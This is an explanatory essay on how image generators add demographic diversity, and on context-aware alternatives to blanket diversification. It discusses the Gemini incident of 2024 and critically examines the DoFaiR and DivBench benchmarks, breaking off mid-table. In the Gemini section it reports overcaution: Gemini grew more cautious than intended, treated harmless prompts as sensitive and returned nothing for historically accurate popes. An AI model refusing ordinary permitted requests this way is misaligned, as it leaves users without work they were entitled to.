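# Context-aware alternatives to blanket diversification in image generators

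## How image generators add diversity, and what went wrong at Google in 2024

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL·E series and Google's Imagen. The prompt "a photo of a lawyer" specifies a profession but not the person's sex, age or skin color, so the model fills in those details from patterns in the captioned images it was trained on. By default, many models fill them in much the same way every time. Developers have therefore added steps, called diversity interventions, that vary the gender, ethnicity or other demographic attributes of the people in the pictures. Blanket diversification means applying such a step to every prompt with people in it, regardless of what else the prompt contains. This approach failed publicly in Google's Gemini app in February 2024.

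### From prompt to picture

In many products, a language model called a prompt rewriter expands or changes the user's prompt, and the image model receives only the rewritten version. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes this arrangement in ChatGPT, where GPT-4 turns the user's message into a more detailed prompt for DALL·E 3. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the documentation for the version of DALL·E 3 that Microsoft hosted until March 2026, gives an example: the rewriter turned "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" into a paragraph that included a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and Mount Rainier. Customers could read the new prompt afterwards, but they could not switch the rewriting off. In newer systems, the language model and the image model are less clearly separate. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), image generation in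 GPT-4o is part of the language model itself.

Developers can add diversity at several points on this path, and the easiest is the rewritten prompt. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* gives the example of changing "a group of pedestrians" to "a diverse group of pedestrians" before the prompt reaches the image model. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in the images tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more varied people when rewriting prompts.

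Guidance works later, while the picture is forming. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, and at each step the prompt pulls the result towards its description. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, added another pull, in a method with the name Fair Diffusion. In their notation an image is

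x = η(p, γ(e, s_e)),

where η is the generation process, p is the user's prompt, which stays as it was, and γ is the extra guidance. The guidance depends on short descriptions e of the values an attribute can take (female and male, say) and on a strength s_e for each. For every picture the program picks at random which value to promote and which to suppress. The user sets the odds, and at even odds about half of the firefighters should come out as women. A lookup table of concepts with known biases, "firefighter" among them, determines when the guidance switches on.

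A developer can also change the image model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a finished model further, using a loss (a measure of error) that steers its images towards a target distribution, the intended mix of groups. The target doesn't have to be equal shares. In one demonstration, they balanced gender and race while keeping age at 75% young and 25% old.

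Any of the three can be blanket or selective. A rule is blanket if it applies regardless of the rest of the prompt. Fair Diffusion's lookup table is crudely selective, since it leaves alone anything that isn't on the list.

### Why developers intervene

An image generator with no added diversity measures can exaggerate real demographic imbalances rather than mirror them. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had Stable Diffusion draw 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They labelled the faces using CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable vectors. They averaged the vectors of real photographs for each of three groups, people who identified as white, Black or Asian, and gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. This method labelled 99% of the generated software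 developers as white, while 56% of real software developers in the United States identified as white. CLIP has biases of its own, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain a gap of 43 points. This is under-diversification, in which a model draws a narrow range of people even though the prompt doesn't call for it.

The problem has persisted as models improved. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4% of them showed men. The male share rose from the oldest version to the third, then fell in the fourth. Commercial systems also have strong defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 minimal prompts such as "a person, photorealistic", and more than 96%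 of the results from both showed white people. Google's model showed more women than men, while OpenAI's showed more men.

### One phrase for every prompt

The simplest intervention is to add a fixed phrase to the end of the prompt. Wan, Wu and colleagues tested two such phrases in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). The first, adapted from Bianchi and colleagues, is "from diverse gender / racial groups". The second is "if all individuals can be a {participant class} irrespective of their genders", where the braces mark a blank to fill in and "skin color or races" replaces "genders" when the concern is race.

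The "irrespective of" wording goes back to Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*. They tested whether ethical advice that names no group, and so gives no visual cue, would change what a model draws. A typical prompt asks for a photo of a lawyer and then adds "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". To score each pair of groups, they took the difference between the two image counts for each profession or scene, added up the differences, and divided by the total number of images. A score of 0 means an even split, and 1 means that only one group appears for each profession or scene. With Stable Diffusion and the gender phrase, the score for professions fell from 0.84 to 0.71 when CLIP labelled the images. Another phrase, "from diverse cultures", had a larger effect on pictures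 of weddings, brides and grooms, where the score fell from 0.92 to 0.33 based on human judges' labels.

So the phrases have some effect, though it is less clear exactly what. As a control, Bansal and colleagues attached advice unrelated to gender, such as "if honesty is the best policy". By the human labels, that phrase moved Stable Diffusion's gender score for professions from 0.82 to 0.53, while the gender phrase moved it only to 0.68. The human judges saw only two professions, police officer and doctor, so this may be noise, but it hardly suggests that the model understood the advice. With the gender phrase, Stable Diffusion drew more women than men as police officers, reversing the bias instead of removing it. Bansal and colleagues say they are not arguing that such phrases are an effective remedy in practice. Bianchi and colleagues tried adding "from diverse cultures" to prompts for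 faces. The software developers and flight attendants became more varied, but "terrorist" still produced faces with Middle Eastern features.

The phrases are unreliable, but the more important defect here is that they make no exceptions, which would be a problem even if they worked perfectly. The blank in the "irrespective of" phrase accepts any noun. The phrase is a fair statement about the law when the noun is "lawyer", but a false statement about the eighteenth century when it is "Founding Father", and the image model then illustrates the false statement. Wan and colleagues show DALL·E 3 depicting the founders of the United States with a racial mix that contradicts the historical record. Across their whole set of historical events, both phrases made DALL·E 3's pictures less accurate.

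Appended phrases are a research tool, but similarly broad rules seem to have reached products. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reproduces what it presents as the standing instructions to the prompt rewriter in ChatGPT. One instruction begins "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people" and requires each person's descent and gender to be stated directly. The rule exempted some cases, including memes and the origins of fictional characters, and required choices to be "grounded in reality".

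OpenAI's published accounts describe a more selective approach. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (2022) describes an intervention that applies when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender. According to the 2023 DALL·E 3 system card, the rewriter likewise adds such details only where the prompt lacks them. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that early versions went too far, at times adding people to scenes or giving human characteristics to things that were not human. OpenAI also tested how well several set-ups followed its rewriting guidelines. Tuned instructions alone scored 64.0, compared with 75.3 when GPT-4 then checked the prompt a second time and 77.1 when a specially trained GPT-3.5 did so. These scores are meaningful only relative to one another. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

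### Gemini in February 2024

Google added the ability to generate images of people to Gemini, its conversational app, at the beginning of February 2024 and took the feature offline within three weeks. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that users who requested German soldiers of the Second World War got images of Black men and Asian women in Nazi uniform. Engadget's own requests for "America's founding fathers" and "Popes throughout the ages" produced people of colour, and when its reporters asked for historically accurate popes, Gemini returned nothing. Gemini also generated glamour shots of Chinese, Jewish and South African couples on request, but not of white couples.

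Morris (2024) reported the pause on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained it the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the feature was built on Imagen 2. Some later accounts differ, including *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025), which names Imagen 3, but Google's own post is the better authority. Raghavan wrote that Google had wanted to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. But he added that the picture should match the request when a user asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular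 cultural or historical setting.

Raghavan named two causes. The tuning that gave Gemini's pictures their variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model had become "way more cautious" than Google intended, treating harmless prompts as sensitive and declining them. The missing exceptions led to the pictures of soldiers and popes, which are examples of over-diversification, meaning that the model varied an attribute the prompt or the facts had already settled. The empty responses look more like a result of the over-caution, and better exceptions to the diversity rule would not have fixed them on their own.

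Google did not specify in the post what it meant by "tuning." The word may refer to further training of a model's weights, but developers also use it for edits to a rewriter's written instructions, as OpenAI does in its DALL·E 3 card. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the post which step between prompt and picture was at fault. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back, but he did not promise a particular fix.

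### Four remedies and a double test

Google could have quickly stopped the images of Black Wehrmacht soldiers by removing the intervention, but that would have brought back any narrow defaults it was meant to correct. The difficulty is in telling fixed attributes from open ones. An attribute is fixed if the prompt's wording, or the facts about what it names, limit it to one or a few values, like the sex of a pope. Otherwise it is open, like the sex of a chief executive. Researchers and developers have four main ways to respect this distinction.

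One alternative to blanket diversification is to retrieve facts first. Wan and colleagues have a language model look up who took part in a historical event and add what it finds to the image model's instructions. Friedrich and colleagues (2025) have a language model assess each prompt, and vary only the attributes it classes as open. A developer can also add examples of prompts that should not show a range to the tuning data, so that the model learns the exceptions. Google's tuning had missed these cases. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user sets the target distribution and a language model writes a separate prompt for each group in it.

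Each remedy has to leave fixed attributes alone and keep variety where attributes are open. Either is easy to achieve alone, so a good score on one means little without the score on the other. A generator that draws only white men will get every pope's sex and every American founder's race right, but it will show no variety among chief executives. One that randomizes everyone's race and sex will vary the chief executives but also depict some popes as women.

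## When a prompt settles who the people are

All four remedies depend on telling fixed attributes from open ones, so the distinction needs an exact definition. For a given prompt and demographic attribute, such as gender, let V be the set of values the attribute could take in any picture, and let A be the set of values consistent with the prompt's wording and the facts about whatever it names. The attribute is open if A = V and fixed if A is smaller than V. Over-diversification means drawing a value outside A.

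The distinction comes from *Beyond Overcorrection* by Friedrich and colleagues, which introduced DivBench, a set of test prompts for image generators. They call attributes "assigned" or "unassigned" and give three grounds for assigning one: the meaning of a word, an institutional or historical rule, and the documented membership of a group. A fourth ground, and the plainest, is that the user states the value.

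### Four ways to fix an attribute

When a user asks for "a white veterinarian", the prompt specifies the person's race. A word's meaning can also specify gender, since actresses and nuns are women. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that image models tend to do better with such explicit words than with "pope", which requires background knowledge about popes.

For a prompt about a pope, the system has to apply the Catholic Church's rule that only a baptized man can hold the office. The rule covers invented popes as well as real ones. No rule keeps women out of the US presidency, but no woman has held it, so the gender of US presidents so far is fixed by the record alone. To check such records, Friedrich and colleagues query Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Their worked example is "King of France", for which every listed holder is male, though the word "king" already implies this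 without a database.

A historical record applies only to pictures of the people in it, so "a US president in 2060" leaves gender open. A rule also covers future officeholders, so "a pope in 2060" has to be a man unless the Church changes its rule. Two grounds can also apply at once. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* reproduces a user's request to Gemini for the King of England. Gemini returned a middle-aged white man, an illustration of Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man. The word "king" rules out the woman, and the record of English and British kings rules out both her and the young Asian man.

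A prompt can fix one attribute and leave another open, so the test applies to each attribute separately:

| Prompt | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| "a white veterinarian" | open | fixed by the user's statement |
| "a female data engineer" | fixed by the user's statement | open |
| "an actress" | fixed by the word's meaning | open |
| "a pope" | fixed by the Church's rule | no rule; the record fixes it for past popes |
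| "US presidents so far" | fixed by the record: all men | fixed by the record: all white except Barack Obama |
| "a nurse" | open | open |

A generator that sorts whole prompts into "diversify" and "leave alone" will therefore go wrong on the female data engineer, whichever bin it chooses.

The presidents also show that a fixed attribute may allow more than one value. The Roman empire recruited legionaries from Britain to Syria and North Africa, so a picture of a legion may include several ethnicities, though almost certainly not Japanese. This range doesn't make the attribute open or justify drawing the permitted groups in equal numbers. Wan and colleagues allow for this in DoFaiR, their benchmark of historical events. For each role in an event, they record the "dominant" groups, which were the most numerous, and the "involved" groups, which were present at all. They define demographic factuality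 as faithfulness to the real distribution, but a picture can match both labels and still get the groups' shares badly wrong.

Sorting real prompts takes judgement, as DivBench's list shows. It puts "wehrmacht soldier" under fixed gender but not fixed race, although people complained about the race of Gemini's soldiers. It also puts "olympic medal winner" under fixed race, which none of the grounds explains. Friedrich and colleagues rightly describe their assignments as one possible categorization among many valid ones.

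### The argument for conditional diversity

The case for varying only the open attributes has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When a prompt leaves an attribute open, the generator still has to draw some value, and without correction it tends to draw the same one.
2. Narrow pictures of an open role do harm, or at least serve users badly.
3. A picture with a value outside A misinforms the viewer or disobeys the user.
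4. A developer can usually work out A from the prompt and the available facts.
5. So the generator should vary open attributes and leave fixed ones alone.

Tests of Stable Diffusion and its commercial rivals support the claim about narrow defaults, and some experimental evidence supports the claim about harm. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes four studies in which participants looked at either a narrow or an inclusive set of six generated images and then answered questions. In one study, the narrow set showed only men and the inclusive set showed equal numbers of men and women. Other participants, 135 for each question, answered without seeing any images. On all four questions, people who had seen the inclusive set gave less biased answers than people who had seen nothing. The results did not differ significantly when participants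 were told that an artist had made the images. Participants answered in the same sitting, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. The comparison with people who saw no images also shows only that inclusive sets reduce bias, which doesn't establish that narrow sets increase it.

Whether a developer can work out A is an empirical question, which the remedies test. The premise about misinforming the viewer is conceptual. It assumes that some things in a picture are factually right or wrong, while others are only customary.

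### What counts as a fact in a picture

*FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact in image generation as information that a person can verify objectively from what is visible, if necessary with the help of reliable sources that the prompt points to. For "a water molecule", it is a fact that two hydrogen atoms join one oxygen atom at an angle, but showing the oxygen in red is only a convention of textbook diagrams. Facts also depend on how specific the prompt is. An image of "three dogs" can show any breed, while "three French bulldogs" requires the features of that breed. Facts depend on the date too. The Statue of Liberty in 1890 should be copper-brown because its green patina had not yet formed.

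These examples of molecules, animals and monuments carry over quite well to people. A pope's sex is fixed, like the number of hydrogen atoms in a molecule. Showing a nurse as a particular sex is a habit of depiction, like coloring oxygen red, and many viewers would miss it if it were absent. "A Wehrmacht soldier" narrows "a soldier" much as "a French bulldog" narrows "a dog", and "the US cabinet" needs a date as much as the statue does.

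Viewers' expectations cannot be the test of whether a prompt settles who the people are. In interviews reported in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), many users valued diversity but often expected familiar or stereotyped figures unless the prompt specified otherwise. One participant said they would be inclined to expect facial hair and dark skin on someone wearing certain clothes. A system that treated such expectations as facts would class many stereotypes as settled by the prompt.

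The same danger affects reference images. In Lim and colleagues' system, one model proposes facts from the prompt, another extracts visible details from a reference picture, and a third discards whatever is conventional or incidental. Given a photograph of a nurse, the third model would have to classify the sitter's sex as incidental, which is harder than classifying an atom's colour that way.

### Hard cases

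The definition of A fails when a prompt is explicitly counterfactual. For "a Black woman as pope", the wording allows only "female" and the Church's rule allows only "male", so no value satisfies both. The wording should take precedence, because the user plainly isn't asking what popes have looked like. Raghavan wrote that people who ask for a specific type of person should get what they ask for. Gemini's female popes were wrong because users had not requested them. A stranger who later sees the picture without its prompt may still mistake it for a photograph of a real event, but that is a reason to label generated images, and it applies equally to a fake photograph of a real pope.

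Prompts about fiction are harder to settle. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, point to *Hamilton*, the Broadway musical in which people of colour play the Founding Fathers. Audiences loved it, so racially inaccurate portrayals of historical figures are evidently not always objectionable. But Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, count it as a failure that Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. Part of the answer is whether the prompt refers to actors or to the people they play. "The cast of a musical about the Founding Fathers" refers to actors, whose ethnicity is open, while "The Founding Fathers signing the Declaration" refers to the men themselves. However, *Hamilton* and the Cumberbatch recommendation both concern actors, so the definition of A gives no reason to judge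 Cumberbatch worse. Anyone who objects to one and applauds the other relies on a view about who has historically lost parts to whom, which can't be settled by looking up facts.

DivBench leaves "farmer" open and fixes the race of "medieval european farmer". Both choices are defensible, but neither covers "a medieval farmer". "Medieval" is a term from European history, yet people were also farming in China and West Africa at the time. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) faced this difficulty on a large scale in *Synthetic History*. They generated 30,000 images from prompts of the form "a person [activity] in the [time period]" and wanted to compare the people shown with the people who would plausibly have been there. They concluded that they could not establish a reliable factual baseline across so many regions, periods and activities, so they asked GPT-4o to estimate a plausible breakdown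 by gender and race.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić could check those estimates only in part. For education, agriculture and work, they used statistics from Our World in Data, a public data collection. GPT-4o's average error on these was 4.64, the lowest of four language models. The collection has no figures on race, so they used continents instead and left the racial estimates untested. They present the estimates as one possible yardstick and decline to prescribe a correct version of the past.

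Even when a prompt is vague about the period, the model's defaults aren't necessarily right. The generator FLUX.1 over-represented men even in scenes of cooking and dining, where GPT-4o's estimates had women in the majority until the twentieth century. A well-designed generator would treat the medieval farmer's gender as open, because women worked the land too. It could leave ethnicity open until it had chosen a region for each picture, then match the people, clothes and crops to that region.

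### Why not labour statistics?

The main objection to the whole scheme comes from "a nurse", which looks like the easiest of the open prompts. When a user asks for the signers of the Declaration of Independence, the generator draws white men because the signers were white men. Most nurses in American hospitals are women, and government statisticians know the proportion far more precisely than any historian knows the make-up of a legion. If the make-up of a group determines how the generator draws the signers, why shouldn't it also determine how it draws a nurse? If it does, the generator must go back to drawing mostly women as nurses and mostly men as chief executives. It would no longer exaggerate the imbalance, as Stable Diffusion did with software developers, but it would still reproduce it accurately.

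The other option is to say that a prompt never settles the demographic makeup of the people shown, and then accuracy about the past looks like an arbitrary preference. After all, the signers were white men because the law and custom of the time excluded everyone else. Jacobi and Sag (2024), in *We are the AI Problem*, trace both the skewed defaults and the botched corrections to this kind of inequality, past and present. They think historical accuracy and aspirational diversity inherently conflict.

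The two prompts differ in whether they refer to particular people. Each face in a picture of the signers stands for someone who existed, so including a woman would be an error that anyone could check. "A nurse" refers to nobody in particular, and a picture of a male nurse contradicts no fact, because some nurses are men. Most nurses are women, but that statistic describes the workforce and doesn't determine which nurse appears when a user asks for an illustration of the role.

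Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, build a test on much the same principle. Working with 19 American statistics on matters such as income, crime and life expectancy, they separate objective queries, which ask for the statistic, from subjective ones, which ask for a judgement about an individual. On the subjective queries, a model should not carry a group's average over to a person. They also prove that accuracy and evenness conflict. Suppose each query has k possible answers and the model answers correctly a fraction a of the time. The evenness of its answers, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, can then be at most

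g_k(a) = −[(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a] / log k.

With two options and 90% accuracy, the ceiling on evenness is about 0.47, and with perfect accuracy it is zero. The bound applies to accuracy and evenness on the same set of queries, so it doesn't prove that Jacobi and Sag are right. A generator that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart can aim for accuracy on one and evenness on the other without contradicting the theorem.

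Huang and colleagues' test shows how easy the principle is to violate. Their objective prompt for image models requests a portrait of a person "representing" the highest or lowest rate of something, such as crime. A single portrait can't express a statistic, yet the prompt makes one face stand for a group's rate, which is the step they warn against.

The line is less clear for a set of portraits. One picture of a male nurse misleads nobody, but if a report on the hospital workforce has twenty pictures of nurses and half of them show men, readers might well get a false idea of that workforce. Prompts about the present can also settle who the people are, since the current US Senate is as specific a group as the signers were. Past roles are the hardest case. "A surgeon in 1850" doesn't identify a particular person, and no single rule excluded women everywhere, but almost every surgeon was a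 man. If A contains every value that ever occurred, gender is open here, and a generator aiming for an even split would make half of its Victorian surgeons women. That seems wrong, so frequency has to count for something in past roles, and a critic may fairly ask why a generator should ignore it for roles in 2026.

One answer is that diversified pictures can conceal exclusion. Wang and colleagues argue that a colour-blind approach ignores historical discrimination, and a picture of racially mixed Founding Fathers hides the fact that the real ones shut other people out. A concern for equality can therefore be a reason for accuracy about the past. But a picture of a balanced boardroom hides present exclusion in the same way. The two cases may still differ, because pictures of current roles may influence who takes up those roles next, while no picture can change who signed the Declaration. This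 argument depends on the effects of pictures, which the viewing experiments have only begun to measure.

Wang and colleagues divide fairness tests for language models into descriptive tests, about the world as it is, and normative tests, about the world as it should be. A third group, correlation tests, such as completing the sentence "The woman worked as", doesn't specify which of the two the answer should reflect. They consider such tests too underspecified to measure whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. The prompt "a nurse" is underspecified in the same way. The reply to the objection shows that images needn't match labour statistics, but it doesn't show that they must follow an even split. Someone has to choose the mix, and *Who Defines Fairness?* lets users choose a target based on published statistics or a uniform spread.

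### An order of precedence

The hard cases suggest an order in which a generator should consult its sources for each attribute:

1. If the user states a value, or asks for a fiction or a counterfactual, follow the user's words.
2. Otherwise, stay within the values that the facts allow, and in a group picture of particular people keep roughly to their real shares.
3. Vary whatever is still open, according to a chosen target distribution.

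The prompt's words take priority over facts so that a user who asks for a Black woman as pope can get that image. Facts take priority over diversity because an attribute is open to variation only when the facts do not settle it. This order applies only to demographic attributes, and a developer may still refuse a request on other grounds, such as an intent to demean.

People could disagree with this order at each step. A museum or a news agency might put facts first and refuse to make realistic pictures of events that never happened, even when the user asks for them. A theatre company might rank diversity above facts as a matter of artistic policy, but it would probably say so in its prompts, and then following the order would give the company what it wants.

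Shaw and colleagues go further and argue against putting the user's intentions first, because a tool that only carries out intentions can entrench bad ones. They also doubt that there is always a clear line between prompts that should and should not show diversity. They see a range of conflicting, sincerely held beliefs, and they hold that the historical record is itself partly a product of power. Their proposed interface searches Wikipedia for controversies about the subject of a prompt and offers the user several competing interpretations, each with a reason, before it generates an image.

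Shaw and colleagues tested their interface on 29 people, who each assembled a collage of ten images. Participants described an added image as an expansion of their original intention 21% of the time with this interface and 3% of the time with a plain one. They gave diversity as a reason for adding an image 48% of the time with this interface, compared with 28% for one that rewrote every prompt using the blanket instruction attributed to ChatGPT. The sample is small, and the study measured reflection rather than whether people got the picture they needed. Even so, its results fit the order of precedence better than its theory does. Participants tended to reject the automatic diversity because they found it unfactual and inauthentic, and in Shaw and colleagues' interface the user still picks the interpretation.

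## Measuring too much and too little diversity

Two benchmarks, each a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method, deal directly with over-diversification. Wan and colleagues built DoFaiR to measure how accurately image generators show the race and gender of historical groups. Friedrich and colleagues built DivBench, which scores both over-diversification and under-diversification. The main published results for retrieving facts come from DoFaiR, and those for language-model judgement come from DivBench, so a flaw in either benchmark weakens the evidence for the remedy tested on it.

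### How DoFaiR decides who was there

DoFaiR has 756 entries, 600 for race and 156 for gender. Each entry pairs a historical event with a group of participants, such as the local population at the founding of the People's Republic of China, and lists the dominant and involved races or genders in that group.

Wan and colleagues produced the entries largely by machine. They asked GPT-4o to list ten famous events from a given period and region whose participants were mostly of a given race or gender, and to name three groups who took part in each event. The periods run from 1700 to 2024, so the set has no Vikings or medieval popes. The process produced 7,741 entries, far more than they had the resources to test, so they kept a sample.

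GPT-4o then wrote search queries for each entry, modeled on handwritten examples from Wan and colleagues such as "Are Chinese people East Asian?". A program ran the queries through Google, kept only Wikipedia results, and passed the best-matching passages back to GPT-4o, which named the dominant and involved groups and cited its evidence. Wan and colleagues dropped entries without evidence. They also removed participant groups with names like "Female workers", because these names state the gender that a generator is supposed to infer from history. Finally, they balanced the set by region, with 100 race entries and 26 gender entries for each of six regions. White people are still a dominant group in 272 of the 600 race entries, compared with 60 for Latinos.

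Two volunteers, both college students, checked a sample of 100 race entries and 30 gender entries. They judged about 93% of the labels correct, and 92% of those for dominant race. At that rate, nearly 50 dominant-race labels in the full set would be wrong. The students agreed perfectly on race, but they were checking GPT-4o's answers against the passages it had cited, and searched further only if those passages were inadequate. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o read Wikipedia correctly, but weaker evidence that Wikipedia can settle questions such as the racial make-up of a crowd in 1740. The gender data also contain a small error, since the published breakdown lists 158 entries involving men out of a total of 156.

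### Four scores for each picture

Wan and colleagues test a generator by asking it for one picture per entry, showing "faces of the representative people" in the group. The program FairFace then finds each face and assigns it one of two genders and one of seven races: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino.

Let n be the number of categories, which is seven for race and two for gender. Let D be the set containing the most common group in the picture, and I the set of all groups in it. D\* and I\* are the corresponding sets in the historical record. The expression |X △ Y| means the number of groups that belong to one of two sets but not to both. The four metrics, averaged over all pictures, are then:

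- Dominant Demographic Accuracy (DDA): 1 − |D △ D\*| / n.
- Involved Demographic Accuracy (IDA): 1 − |I △ I\*| / n.
- Involved Demographic F-1 (IDF): a combination of two F1 scores, one for the groups that took part and one for those that did not. The F1 score for the groups that took part is 2c / (2c + f + m), where c is the number of groups the picture shows correctly, f the number it shows wrongly, and m the number it leaves out.
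- Factual Diversity Divergence (FDD): (|I| − |I\*|) / n. A positive value means that the picture shows more groups than were really there, and a negative value means fewer.

A generated picture of the signers of the Declaration of Independence might show four white faces, one Black, one East Asian and one Indian. The actual signers were all white men. DDA is 100% because white is the most common race in the picture, even though this is the kind of picture people complained about. IDA is 4/7, or 57.1%, because the picture includes three races that should be absent. The F1 score for the involved groups is 0.4, and FDD is +3/7, or 42.9%. IDA and FDD are therefore more useful than DDA for failures like Gemini's.

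DDA also gives a completely wrong picture a higher score for race than for gender. Suppose white people were the dominant group, but every face in the picture is Black. The picture is wrong about those two races but right that the other five were not dominant, so it scores 5/7, or 71.4%. A picture that shows only women where there were only men is wrong about both gender categories and scores 0. Wan and colleagues conclude that models are less accurate about race than about gender, partly because untreated DALL·E 3 has a DDA of 77.38% for race and 82.84% for gender. The conclusion may well be right, but those two numbers understate the difference, because the lowest score for a completely wrong picture is 71.4% for race and 0 for gender.

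You could calculate the share of pictures with the right dominant race from the average score only if every entry and every picture had exactly one dominant group. But the 600 race entries carry 753 dominant labels, so many of them name two or more groups, and two races can also tie for first place in a picture. An average of 78.6% could come from four pictures, one entirely right and three wrong. It could also come from two pictures, one wrong and one that shows only one of two dominant races, which scores 6/7. Stable Diffusion scores 78.23% without any intervention, which is close to that average, so its score alone doesn't show how many of its pictures were right.

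The credit for absent groups also makes the accuracy scores easy to game. Calculations from the published label counts, assuming they contain no duplicates, show that a generator that drew only white faces for every historical event would score 80.7% on DDA for race and 71.7% on IDA. It would therefore appear more factual than untreated DALL·E 3, which scores 77.38% and 64.90%. Only its FDD, at about −18%, would indicate a problem.

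FDD isn't enough on its own either, because it compares the number of groups and ignores which groups they are. Replacing every white signer with a Black one leaves it at zero, a perfect score. FDD can also be positive or negative, so an image with one group too many and another with one too few average to zero.

### The factuality tax

Wan and colleagues use the term "factuality tax" for the accuracy that a generator loses when a developer adds a diversity phrase to its prompts. They tested their two blanket phrases on DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. The results for involved groups (IDA, in percent) were:

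| Generator and attribute | No phrase | "From diverse…" | "Irrespective of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, race | 64.90 | 56.63 | 56.39 |
| DALL·E 3, gender | 78.36 | 71.68 | 69.72 |
| Stable Diffusion, race | 63.70 | 58.56 | 60.79 |
| Stable Diffusion, gender | 71.79 | 71.68 | 70.65 |

Accuracy falls in every row, by 6 to 9 points for DALL·E 3 and by 0.1 to 5 points for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion probably loses less because it follows the intervention phrases less closely, so they have less effect on its accuracy.

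FDD is easier to picture when converted into numbers of groups. The average race entry involves about 2.3 races. DALL·E 3's pictures show 1.3 more races than the record when the prompt has no diversity phrase, 2.0 more with "from diverse racial groups" and 2.2 more with the "irrespective of" phrase. The excess without a phrase is odd, since the prompt doesn't ask for diversity. It may reflect OpenAI's own prompt rewriter, because Wan and colleagues used DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API with default settings. Some of it may also come from FairFace misclassifying faces in crowded pictures. If the rewriter is responsible, the row without a phrase already includes a diversity intervention, and the table understates how much such interventions reduce accuracy in total.

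Wan and colleagues also compared each entry before and after adding a phrase. The number of races rose in 54.7% of the race entries, and in 63.8% of those cases accuracy fell. For gender, the figures were 38.6% and 68.1%. In roughly a third of the cases where diversity rose, accuracy did not fall, presumably because the original picture had left out people who belonged in it.

The study's two best-known figures are averages. The phrases increased divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66% and lowered accuracy by 11.03%. Both are relative changes, not percentage points. The first figure matches the mean of four increases in DALL·E 3's FDD, 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender, and doesn't include Stable Diffusion. The gender increases account for most of that average, and they are so large because the starting value was only 5.22%. The same calculation on DALL·E 3's IDA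 gives a fall of 11.35%, close to the published 11.03%.

Another problem is that the gender results probably contain a copying error. With the phrase "from diverse gender groups", DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical scores on all four metrics, to two decimal places (81.12, 71.68, 62.70 and 21.33), which is very unlikely to happen by chance with two unrelated models. If the DALL·E 3 row is the wrong one, the 181.66% is also wrong, because one of its four components comes from that row. The mean of the other three is 139%. The race results for DALL·E 3 do not depend on the doubtful row, so they are better evidence for the tax. In those results, both phrases lower IDA by more than 8 points and DDA by about 5.

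### "Pope" and "CEO" in DivBench

Every entry in DoFaiR has a historical answer, so the benchmark contains no open prompts. A generator could draw every chief executive as a white man without lowering its score. Wan and colleagues also request only one picture per entry, so the benchmark cannot measure how much a generator's pictures vary for the same prompt.

DivBench fills both gaps on a smaller scale. Friedrich and colleagues chose 60 short descriptions of people. Gender and race are both open in 20 ("farmer", "detective", "software developer"), gender is fixed in 20 ("nun", "pope", "firewoman") and race is fixed in 20 ("viking", "samurai", "maasai person"). They generated 100 images for each description. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, then labeled the person in each image as female or male and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western.

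They borrow their metrics from information retrieval. Precision is the share of the labels found in the pictures that are correct for the prompt, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the pictures include:

precision = correct labels / labels found

recall = correct labels / labels possible for the prompt

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision indicates over-diversification and low recall indicates under-diversification. For the gender of a pope, the only correct label is "male". For the gender of a CEO, "male" and "female" are both correct. If a label counts as found whenever it appears among the 100 images, the scores are:

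| Prompt | Images show | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pope" | only men | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "pope" | men and women | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
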